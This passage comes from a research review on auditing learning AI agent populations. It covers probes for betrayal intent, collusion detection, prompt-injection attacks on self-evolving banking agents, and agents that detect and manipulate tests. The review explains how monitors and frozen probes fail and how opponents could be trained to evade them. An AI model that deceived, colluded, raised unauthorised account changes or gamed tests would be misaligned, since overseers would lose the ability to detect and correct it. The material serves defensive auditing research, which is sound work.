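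In another experiment, Yan and colleagues added ten of the behaviours, with examples of each, to the prompt of a Qwen3 model that had not trained on Diplomacy. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of 14.2%. They report ten games in each condition and a significant difference (*t* = 2.91, *p* = 0.006). But with ten games, the averages and spreads they give produce a *t* of about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Getting 2.91 would take twenty games in each condition. The experiment also changed the model's prompt rather than its activations, so it can't show that any feature inside the trained model causes these behaviours.

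The records gave an early sign of which run would fail. From batch 6, a feature linked to the command that ends a phase of the game behaved differently in the two runs, but their rewards didn't diverge until batch 9. The failing run never learned to use the command properly. However, the comparison covers only one run of each kind, and the researchers found the feature after they knew which run had failed. Someone watching a live run would have to know in advance which of the many features to watch.

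Two other features showed that Qwen had started sending duplicate messages, which earned a small reward, and writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both behaviors.

### What a fixed outside reader can detect

Gemma's features respond the same way to a given passage whether Qwen wrote it in batch 1 or batch 25, so any change in their activations must come from the text. Researchers could use Gemma to compare many agents, even ones with different architectures, without the drift that can affect an SAE applied to a model in training.

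But these readings reflect Qwen's own activations only where they affect its writing. Suppose Qwen has a direction for "I intend to betray this player", and training rotates it by 90 degrees while the messages stay the same. A frozen probe on Qwen would fall to chance, but Gemma's readings would be identical. Conversely, a small change inside Qwen might make it write like Napoleon, which would change Gemma's readings a great deal while leaving most of Qwen's features intact.

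An outside reader also has no access to the agents' private conventions. If two agents began using the word "alliance" to signal something else, Gemma's features would still respond to its ordinary meaning.

### Six opponents that probably did not learn

Yan and colleagues don't identify the other six players, but they were probably running Grok-4-fast, another language model, with frozen weights. Good Start Labs, where several of the researchers work, published a model card for *Diplomacy RL* that describes a Qwen3-235B model trained as France against six such players. The card doesn't mention the study, but it probably describes the successful run, because the number of batches, games per batch, learning rate and main rewards all match.

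If so, only one of the seven players was learning. The opponents could respond to Qwen's messages during a game but didn't improve between games, so the study shows how a model's writing changes as it adapts to fixed opponents. Opponents that also learned might have stopped believing the emperor's threats, and Qwen might then have dropped the persona.

### Probes for an opponent's strategy

Other researchers have looked inside language models as they play, but with the models' weights fixed. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games with two actions, A and B. The opponent's probability of choosing A stayed the same within a game but varied between games, so the model had to estimate it from past moves. Linear probes on the models' middle layers estimated this probability more accurately than the models did when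 asked directly.

For this simple quantity, the probes may have found little more than a running count of the opponent's moves, since a predictor that used only the information in the prompt did almost as well. The probes had a clearer advantage when the prompt described two types of opponent and the model had to tell which one it faced. In the easiest version, they identified the type with over 75% accuracy in the larger models, while predictors that used only the prompt stayed near chance on this kind of question.

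The models' estimates became less responsive to the opponent's moves as a game went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and the other plays it 40% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the first type should double, because 0.8/0.4 = 2. In early rounds, the estimates decoded from Llama 3.1 changed by about the right amount, but later they changed too little. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and the correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value.

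This could matter a great deal if an opponent switched strategy late in a game, because the model might be slow to update its estimate. A probe that still indicated the old strategy would then be reading the model's estimate correctly, even though that estimate was out of date. Sobotka and colleagues didn't test this, because the opponents in these games never switched, although the prompt included a warning that they might.

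To test whether the models used these estimates, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations. In about 70% of trials, this moved the model's play closer to how it would play against the corresponding opponent (chance is 50%). In a version of poker, the effect on one model was no better than chance. In about 95% of the two-action games, a model would have earned more by choosing the best response to the estimate the probe decoded. One reason was that the models strongly preferred whichever action was labeled A. Researchers could therefore decode what a model has inferred about its opponent and still predict its next move badly.

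### A probe for intended betrayal

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma 3 play it for 30 rounds and exchange messages after each round. Prompts told some copies to be benevolent, some to be deceptive and some just to maximise their payoff. Each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

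Because of these reversals, a deceptive player that promised to cooperate and then defected had either meant to defect or chosen to cooperate and had its move reversed. A probe on the player's activations at the moment of decision separated the two cases perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. A classifier that used facts from the prompt, such as past moves, scored 0.76, and one that used the text of the message scored 0.65. Using the player's written reasoning was no better than chance (0.50).

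Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidental defections, so the perfect score depends on few examples. The timing of the measurement is a bigger problem, because the activations came from the moment the model declared its choice. A network that is about to write "defect" must represent that choice in some form, so the same probe might work equally well on a player that defects openly. The evidence for planned betrayal would be stronger if a probe could detect it while the model was still writing its promise.

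Tirapongprasert and colleagues also analysed how a population of these players might evolve, using an equation in which types that earn more than average become more common. According to their payoff table, benevolent players in an equal mix of the three types earn an average of 1.97 per round, neutral players 1.91 and deceptive players 1.59, so the deceptive type starts to decline. The players are not trained and only their mix of partners changes, so a probe fitted to one of them would still be reading the same network.

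Deception was much more successful in another game, in which four players shared a resource that some of them had to maintain. When the players could exchange messages, one deceptive player among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, while each of the others earned 1.38. A probe for deceptive intent might work in both games, but it would detect a losing strategy in the first and a winning strategy in the second, so treating its output as a sign of good or bad play would fail the meaning test.

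### Tic-tac-toe during training

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models without an opponent. They used reinforcement learning to teach the models to find the best move in single tic-tac-toe positions, with correct answers computed in advance. In the best of these models, refitted probes perfectly identified whose turn it was and the stage of the game, both before and after training. Probes for harder properties, such as whether the player had to block a threat, scored lower, and training changed their scores by no more than about 0.005.

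Meanwhile, the arrangement of the activations changed considerably. Nagar and Tan used SAE features to make two-dimensional maps of the game positions, then measured how clearly each property separated the positions along the map's main axis. At layer 12, the measure for whose turn it was fell to about a seventeenth, while the measure for the stage of the game rose 8.5-fold. The mapping method can distort distances, so the exact ratios don't mean much. A refitted probe would not have detected any of this reorganisation.

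The researchers also used activation patching to test which layers influenced the chosen move, on 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. When they copied activations at layer 25 of 28 from one board to the other, the model chose the first board's best move on the second in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. It was easy to decode whose turn it was from the middle layers, but steering along that direction there did not change the move. Steering along random directions of the same size did disrupt it.

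Nagar and Tan don't report testing a probe from one checkpoint on another checkpoint. The reorganisation is a reason to worry that old probes might fail, but it doesn't prove that they would. For example, if training only stretched the activations along the direction for the stage of the game, a frozen probe that read a perpendicular direction would keep working.

### Collusion with and without instructions

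A monitor for a group of agents may have to detect behavior that involves several of them, such as collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark that tests whether probes can do this. In its main scenarios, four copies of a language model form a committee and vote on a decision. In half of the runs, some copies receive instructions to collude. A probe learns to separate the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones, and scores each agent.

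The next step is to combine the scores into a verdict on the whole group. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 0 would give 2.5, and four scores of 3 would give zero. If further training raised every agent's score by the same amount, the first method could start raising false alarms, but the second method's result would not change.

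Rose and colleagues trained the probes only on the committee scenarios and applied them unchanged to other tasks. In a card game with covert signals, the best method for each of four models had an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00. Detection was harder in six other kinds of scenario, including code review and news writing. With Llama 3.1, the best method detected only 38% of colluding groups at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

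In all of these tasks, prompts told the agents to collude, so the probes could have been detecting the instruction. Rose and colleagues therefore tried a setting without that instruction. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a software bug kept them from sending enough information for a proper check. Some approved the work anyway, and the researchers classed 229 of the 480 rounds as collusive. The best of their five methods had an AUC of 0.728, another had 0.638, and the other three were at chance. Collusion would also have been hard to spot by reading the transcripts, because a language-model judge found explicit reasoning about it in only two of the 229 rounds.

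The agents had no further training, so training can't explain this drop. The probes may have learned to recognise agents that are following an instruction to collude. But as Rose and colleagues acknowledge, approving unchecked work might be poor judgement rather than collusion, in which case there was less collusion to detect than the labels indicate. The groups also had two members instead of four, which may have affected the methods that combine scores.

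Agents that train together could learn to collude without anyone telling them to, so a near-perfect score on instructed collusion is weak evidence that a probe would detect collusion that emerges in training. Fixed thresholds may be another weakness. Rose and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues, who told colluding agents that someone was monitoring them. The probes still ranked the agents well, but a fixed threshold sometimes caught far fewer of them.

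### The missing direct test

There appears to be no published study that fixes a probe, circuit or steering direction and follows it through a population of language models as they learn from one another. The GPT-Red project trained attackers and defenders together, but its researchers reported only how the models behaved. The studies of game records and activations each cover a different part of the question:

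| Study | Did the studied model's weights change? | Did the other players learn? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Yes | Probably not | How a model's writing changes during training |
| Nagar and Tan | Yes | There were none | Which concepts stay decodable during training |
| Sobotka and colleagues | No | No | Whether a model represents an opponent's strategy and uses it |
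| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | No | No | Whether activations reveal an intended move |
| Rose and colleagues | No | No | Whether a frozen probe works in unfamiliar situations |

Adding these results together doesn't answer the question, because changes in the weights and in the opponents may interact. Suppose a probe's accuracy falls by 5 percentage points when only the weights change, and by 5 points when only the opponents do. When both change, accuracy could fall by 10 points. It could fall much further if each new opposing strategy makes the model's features drift again, or less if opponents keep returning to strategies the model has already learned to handle.

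*SPIRAL* (Bo Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable setting for the experiment because a language model plays zero-sum games against continually improving versions of itself, so the player and its opponent change together. In a card game, researchers could fit two probes to an early checkpoint, one for the strength of the player's own hand and one for the opponent's next move. The two tests from the first section would then separate the effects of changing weights from those of changing inputs.

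As with CoDeL's defenders, researchers would also need a second copy of the model, trained for just as long against a fixed opponent. For Diplomacy, that copy may already exist. Good Start Labs has published the weights that its training run added to Qwen and offers earlier checkpoints on request, so researchers could run the frozen-probe test on Qwen's own activations without paying for another training run.

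## Auditing a population that keeps changing

Companies already run agents that keep learning after release, so auditors have to decide what to certify before anyone has run these experiments. Suppose four poker networks train against one another, and an auditor has a probe that detects when two of them collude. The probe passes its tests on Monday, but by Friday the networks have trained further and played new opponents. Whether Monday's result still applies depends on what the auditor certified.

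### What an auditor can certify

The narrowest audit covers a single checkpoint on a stated set of inputs. A saved checkpoint never changes, so another auditor can repeat the test years later. This suits scientific claims, such as the discovery of Leela's look-ahead circuit, but it is less useful for safety because the networks people use soon differ from that checkpoint.

An auditor can also certify an agent together with its current partners. This makes sense for a company that runs a fixed team of agents, because an agent that is reliable with one partner may not be with another, as in Hanabi. But the certificate lapses whenever any member changes, which happens four times a week in a team of four agents that are each updated weekly.

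The broadest option is to audit the process that produces new agents, much as a factory inspector approves a production line instead of every item. This suits agents that change too often to test individually. But it requires evidence from repeated runs of the process, which are expensive. Even if 20 independent training runs all produced acceptable agents, the true share of unacceptable ones could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Developers also keep revising their training methods, so the process may not stay the same for 20 runs.

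These choices work best together. The auditor can tie each interpretability finding to a checkpoint, tie deployment approval to a particular team, and use evidence about the process to decide how soon to test again.

### Whether testing behaviour is enough

One could argue that auditors should observe what agents do instead of using probes. Harm comes from behaviour, and a behavioural test doesn't depend on where a network stores a concept, so an auditor can give the same task to two checkpoints with completely different internals and compare the results. The Go research supports this view to some extent, because games against new adversaries showed that KataGo's repairs had failed, and nobody had shown that its activations would have revealed this.

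But those games also show the limits of behavioural tests, since the repaired networks did well until someone trained another adversary. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, make the same point about testing language models on a fixed set of attacks. They propose evolving populations of attackers and defenders in turn, and scoring each member against the whole opposing population. Defenders would also lose points for refusing harmless requests. Their position paper borrows this method from military simulations and offers no evidence yet that it works on language models.

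Agents may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". This is probably the best reason to keep looking inside the network, because a probe might detect a plan that the agent hides during a test. But researchers also fit probes on episodes with particular opponents, so probe results need a record of who those opponents were, just as behavioral test results do.

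### Agents that learn after release

An agent can change a great deal while its weights stay fixed. Some agents write down lessons from past tasks and add them to later prompts. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, 2026) audited three methods for doing this in a simulated bank. The agent was a language model, Qwen 3.7 Flash, that used banking tools for tasks such as paying a bill. It faced prompt injection attacks in the text that the tools returned.

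One method, SkillOpt, keeps a document of advice and edits it based on experience. Another, ReasoningBank, stores lessons from successes and failures and retrieves them for similar tasks. Both learned only from harmless tasks.

| | No learning | SkillOpt | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed correctly | 74.1% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Attacks in which the agent saw the injected text | 82.0% | 94.3% | 80.2% |
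| Success rate of the attacks it saw | 60.5% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Success rate of all attacks | 49.6% | 53.0% | 47.4% |
| Attacks that led to unauthorised account changes | 58.3% | 68.5% | 59.5% |

The success rate of all attacks is the product of the two rows above it. SkillOpt's advice encouraged the agent to check past transactions and files before acting. This may have helped with ordinary tasks, but it also exposed the agent to more injected text. The agent resisted that text slightly better than before, but not enough to offset seeing it more often.

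Measuring only accuracy would have shown an improvement of 9.6 percentage points and no warning sign. Measuring attack success as well would have shown a 3.4-point rise in successful attacks. Li and Zhu found the largest change for the worse in the agent's actions, a 10.2-point rise in unauthorised account changes, only when they compared the final state of the accounts with what the user had authorised. That measure includes payments that went wrong in ways the attacker had not asked for.

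In three repeats of the whole learning process, unauthorised changes rose each time, by 0.7 to 17.8 points, but attack success rose twice and fell once. The study covers one model and one simulated bank, and with only one round of learning it can't show whether such changes build up. ReasoningBank improved accuracy more than SkillOpt did and didn't raise attack success, so better performance doesn't have to come with weaker security.

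A low rate of bad behaviour is reassuring only if the agent is still doing its job. The third method, Agent Workflow Memory, at first seemed to make the agent much safer, because only 19.5% of attacks succeeded. But the agent also completed only 31.9% of harmless tasks. Its stored workflows recorded actions in a text format that the banking software ignored, and the agent used no tools in 70% of episodes. When Li and Zhu removed the formatting tags, the agent completed 75.6% of harmless tasks, and attack success rose to 57.5%.

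The model's weights never changed, but SkillOpt's advice became part of the prompt, so a frozen probe would have received unfamiliar inputs in every episode. An auditor who planned to retest the probe only after weight updates would never have checked whether it still worked on those inputs.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers on agents that update their own memory, tools, workflows or weights, and on closely related systems. They found much work on keeping harmful information out and limiting its immediate effects, but little on whether a repair still holds once the agent resumes learning. One successful attempt proves that an attack works, but recovery is harder to prove because the harmful information may have spread. For example, an agent might copy a malicious instruction from an email into its notes and later turn those notes into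 a standard procedure, which would remain even if someone deleted the notes. Chen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to track an agent over time instead of measuring it once.

### Certifying what words mean

When agents work together, their shared vocabulary may need an audit too. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying it one term at a time. Both agents see the same events and, for each one, either judge whether a term such as "high-risk" applies or give a neutral answer. Every answer goes into a public record, so outsiders can check the result.

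If the agents contradict each other in a share *p* of the *k* events on which both gave a definite answer, the protocol calculates an upper limit on their true rate of contradiction:

u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k),

where *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The term passes if *u* is below a chosen threshold and both agents give definite answers often enough. With a threshold of 5%, two agents that never contradict each other need 52 comparisons to certify a term. A single contradiction raises this to 87. For important decisions, the agents then use only certified terms.

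Certificates can go out of date, so the protocol retests the terms on new events. In a simulation with six terms, Schoenegger and colleagues changed what one agent meant by some of its vocabulary. While the old certificates stayed in force, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting removed the affected term and brought disagreement back to about 2%, but left an average of 3.5 certified terms instead of 4.4. The average rose to 4.0 when one agent then adopted the other's meaning.

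They also tested the protocol on two versions of a small language model that they had trained to moderate content differently. Restricting the models to certified terms cut disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%, but the only certified terms were "benign" and "sensitive". The models could not use "harmful", a term that is nearly essential for content moderation.

The protocol also checks only whether the agents agree with each other. In the scout's game from the section on conventions, the scout and digger could both start using A for right instead of left. They would still pass every test, but a human who relied on the old meaning would misread every message. Since the public record keeps the old answers, auditors could catch this by including some old events in each new test.

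Another assumption is that the agents answer honestly. In February 2026, Schoenegger and colleagues thought current systems probably couldn't fake agreement during certification and exploit the difference later. Anthropic has warned about models that detect and manipulate tests, so auditors shouldn't count on that. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest testing at random times as a future safeguard, but it seems worth doing now.

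### The auditor's tools change too

Auditors increasingly use AI agents of their own to generate attacks and grade the results. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people test a shopping assistant with and without help from such agents. The average share of attacks that the testers judged successful rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with help. But the testers relied heavily on the agents' judgements and submitted 150 of 160 AI-written reports without editing them.

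The researchers then interviewed four responsible AI practitioners. The practitioners wanted to replay successful attacks after a fix and to know whether the auditing agents were up to date. Four interviews can't establish what the profession needs, but the reasoning is sound. The target may fail less often because it has improved, or only because the attack generator has become stale. Park and colleagues therefore recommend recording the version of every auditing agent and evaluating these agents regularly.

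An auditing agent might break its target in 14% of attempts in January, while a newer agent breaks the updated target in 8% in June. To interpret the drop, researchers could run June's agent on January's target. If it succeeds 8% of the time there too, the comparison gives no evidence that the updated target is harder to break. This test requires saved versions of both the agents and the targets.

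The same goes for interpretability tools, such as SAEs and circuit-finding methods. An auditor who switches tools should run the old and new ones on the same checkpoint at least once before comparing earlier results with later ones.

### What current rules require

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

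Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code agree to carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They must update their report to the AI Office if they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined their case for the model's safety. Examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. If a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

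The code lists collusion, poor coordination and interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of risk, but its examples of reasons to update a report don't include a change in those other agents. Such a change could still count if, say, a new kind of adversary cast doubt on old test results. The code also asks companies to list foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold, and they must update the report if one occurs. A company could therefore list the retraining of agents that its model works with. A company that doesn't might conclude that an unchanged model needs no new report, even if every agent around it has changed.

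The code does not clearly cover agents that edit their own notes. It applies to models, not to the larger systems built from them, although companies must consider how people will foreseeably integrate a model and must monitor the systems they run themselves. The duty to finish an assessment before release applies to deliberate changes to a model, so an agent that rewrites its own notes may not trigger it.

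Martino Lena points out that companies still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible. For agents that learn together, it would help if the classification included which opponents the company used in testing and how large a change it considers worth reporting.

Anthropic's policy relies on Risk Reports, which describe the safety of its models at the time of publication. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how earlier versions of the policy set required safeguards for each capability level and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't meet them. The current version, from July 2026, plans for alignment assessments that make meaningful use of mechanistic interpretability. It also acknowledges that, because attackers continually adapt, the company can't guarantee that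 its safeguards will always meet the standard it recommends.

Anthropic also suggests that a developer could provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for every release. Something like this is probably unavoidable when a population produces new checkpoints every hour. But the developer would need evidence that each new agent still belongs to the category. Similar scores on ordinary tasks would not be enough, because SkillOpt's agent was better at its job but also made more unauthorised changes.

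### A procedure for repeated audits

The evidence in the earlier sections suggests the following procedure:

1. Record the checkpoint, opponents, partners and inputs behind each finding, along with the agent's notes and tools and the version of each auditing tool.
2. Run the old probe unchanged on the new checkpoint, and fit a new probe for comparison.
3. Repeat the interventions behind each safety claim at their original strength, and compare them with random changes of the same size.
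4. Test the agents against current opponents, archived opponents, and new opponents trained to beat them.
5. Report the worst result as well as the average, and state how many combinations you tested.
6. Decide in advance which changes will trigger another audit.

If the comparison in step 2 shows that only the new probe works, the auditor should replace the old one and recheck any recent decisions that relied on it. If both fail, the auditor needs another way to monitor the behaviour.

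Step 4 takes the most resources and is probably the most informative. Archived opponents show only whether an agent can still handle old strategies, so the audit needs new opponents too. If the auditor wants to know how easily an opponent can evade the monitor, the new opponents should also be rewarded for evading it. The auditor should report how much computing power the search used, because failing to find a successful attack means little if the attacker trained for only ten minutes. The monitored agents should not receive that reward, since they could learn to evade the probe without giving up the unwanted behaviour. Raj and Deb add that developers should restrict access to the evolved attackers, which are themselves dangerous.

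Different changes call for different tests:

| What changed | What to repeat first |
|---|---|
| The agent's weights | The old probe and interventions on a fixed set of inputs |
| The agent's notes, prompt or tools | The old probe on recent episodes |
| Opponents or partners | Games with the new agents, with new labels where the right answer depends on them |
| The auditing tools | The new tools on an old checkpoint |
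| Nothing known, but a set time has passed | A small sample of all the tests |

Checking a probe after a weight update can take little work. An auditor might keep 500 positions with labels that don't depend on the opponent, such as whether a poker hand is strong, and run them through every new checkpoint without adding new labels. If the old probe's accuracy falls by more than an agreed amount, the auditor begins the full audit. This check can't detect problems that arise only in new situations, so the auditor also has to watch for new opponents.

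A fixed schedule alone is a poor way to decide when to audit. Features can change quickly and then settle, as they did in Du and colleagues' experiment, so a monthly audit could come long after the change. It would be better to audit soon after a major shift in the opponents' strategy or the training data, and again once the agent has settled.

### Four agents and sixteen opponents

Suppose an auditor wants to measure a frozen probe's accuracy on each of four agents, and tests each agent against 16 current and archived opponents. With 200 labelled episodes per pairing, the audit needs 4 × 16 × 200 = 12,800 episodes.

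The 95% margin of error for each pairing is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. It is largest when the probe is right half the time. At 90% accuracy, it is about 4 points.

Average accuracy can hide a serious failure. If the probe is right 90% of the time in 63 pairings and 40% of the time in the last one, its average is still 89%. An opponent that could choose whom to play would look for that last pairing, so the auditor should report the worst result.

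But the lowest of 64 measured accuracies will be low partly by chance. If the true accuracy were 90% in every pairing, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be around 85%. We would also expect about three of the 64 95% confidence intervals to miss the true value. One remedy is to widen every interval enough to give 95% confidence in all 64 at once, but this raises the maximum margin from 7 to 12 points.

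Retesting is often a better use of the money. The auditor could run 800 new episodes for each of the eight pairings with the lowest scores, ignoring the original ones. This adds 6,400 episodes and reduces the margin of error for those pairings to at most 3.5 points. Running 800 episodes for all 64 pairings would take 51,200.

Running more episodes doesn't make up for testing few opponents. Even if the probe worked well against all 16, and they were a random sample of the opponents the agents might meet, up to 17% of such opponents could still defeat it, at 95% confidence. The real risk could be higher because an adversary that searches for weaknesses is not a random draw. This is another reason to spend part of the budget on training new opponents. However, doubling both the agents and the opponents would quadruple the pairings to 256, which would require 51,200 episodes at 200 per pairing.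 Raj and Deb suggest testing only a sample of opponents or using a cheaper model to predict results. Either would save money but could miss a pairing in which the probe fails.

Labelling episodes may take more effort than running them. If a person needs two minutes to decide whether an episode involved collusion, labelling 12,800 episodes takes about 427 hours. Software can sometimes label episodes, as when Li and Zhu compared account balances and payments with what the user had authorised. Collusion and deception are harder to label because the label may depend on what an agent intended. Instructing agents to collude makes labelling easy, but NARCBench showed that probes trained on such episodes can do much worse on episodes without the instruction. Language models can also label episodes, though people who review those labels may accept nearly all of them, as the testers of the shopping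 assistant did.

The problem is worse when the behaviour is rare. If agents collude in 4% of episodes, 200 episodes contain about eight cases, and the margin of error for the share that the probe catches is as much as 35 percentage points. Collecting 200 cases per pairing would take about 5,000 episodes each, or 320,000 in all. An auditor could deliberately create situations that reward collusion, but would have to report that the detection rate comes from those situations.

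Some episodes will have no usable label. If reviewers can label only 180 of the 200 episodes in a pairing, and the probe is right on 162 of them, its accuracy on the labeled episodes is 90%, but its accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 81% to 91%. The probe probably also has trouble with the episodes that reviewers can't agree on, so the true figure may well be closer to 81%.
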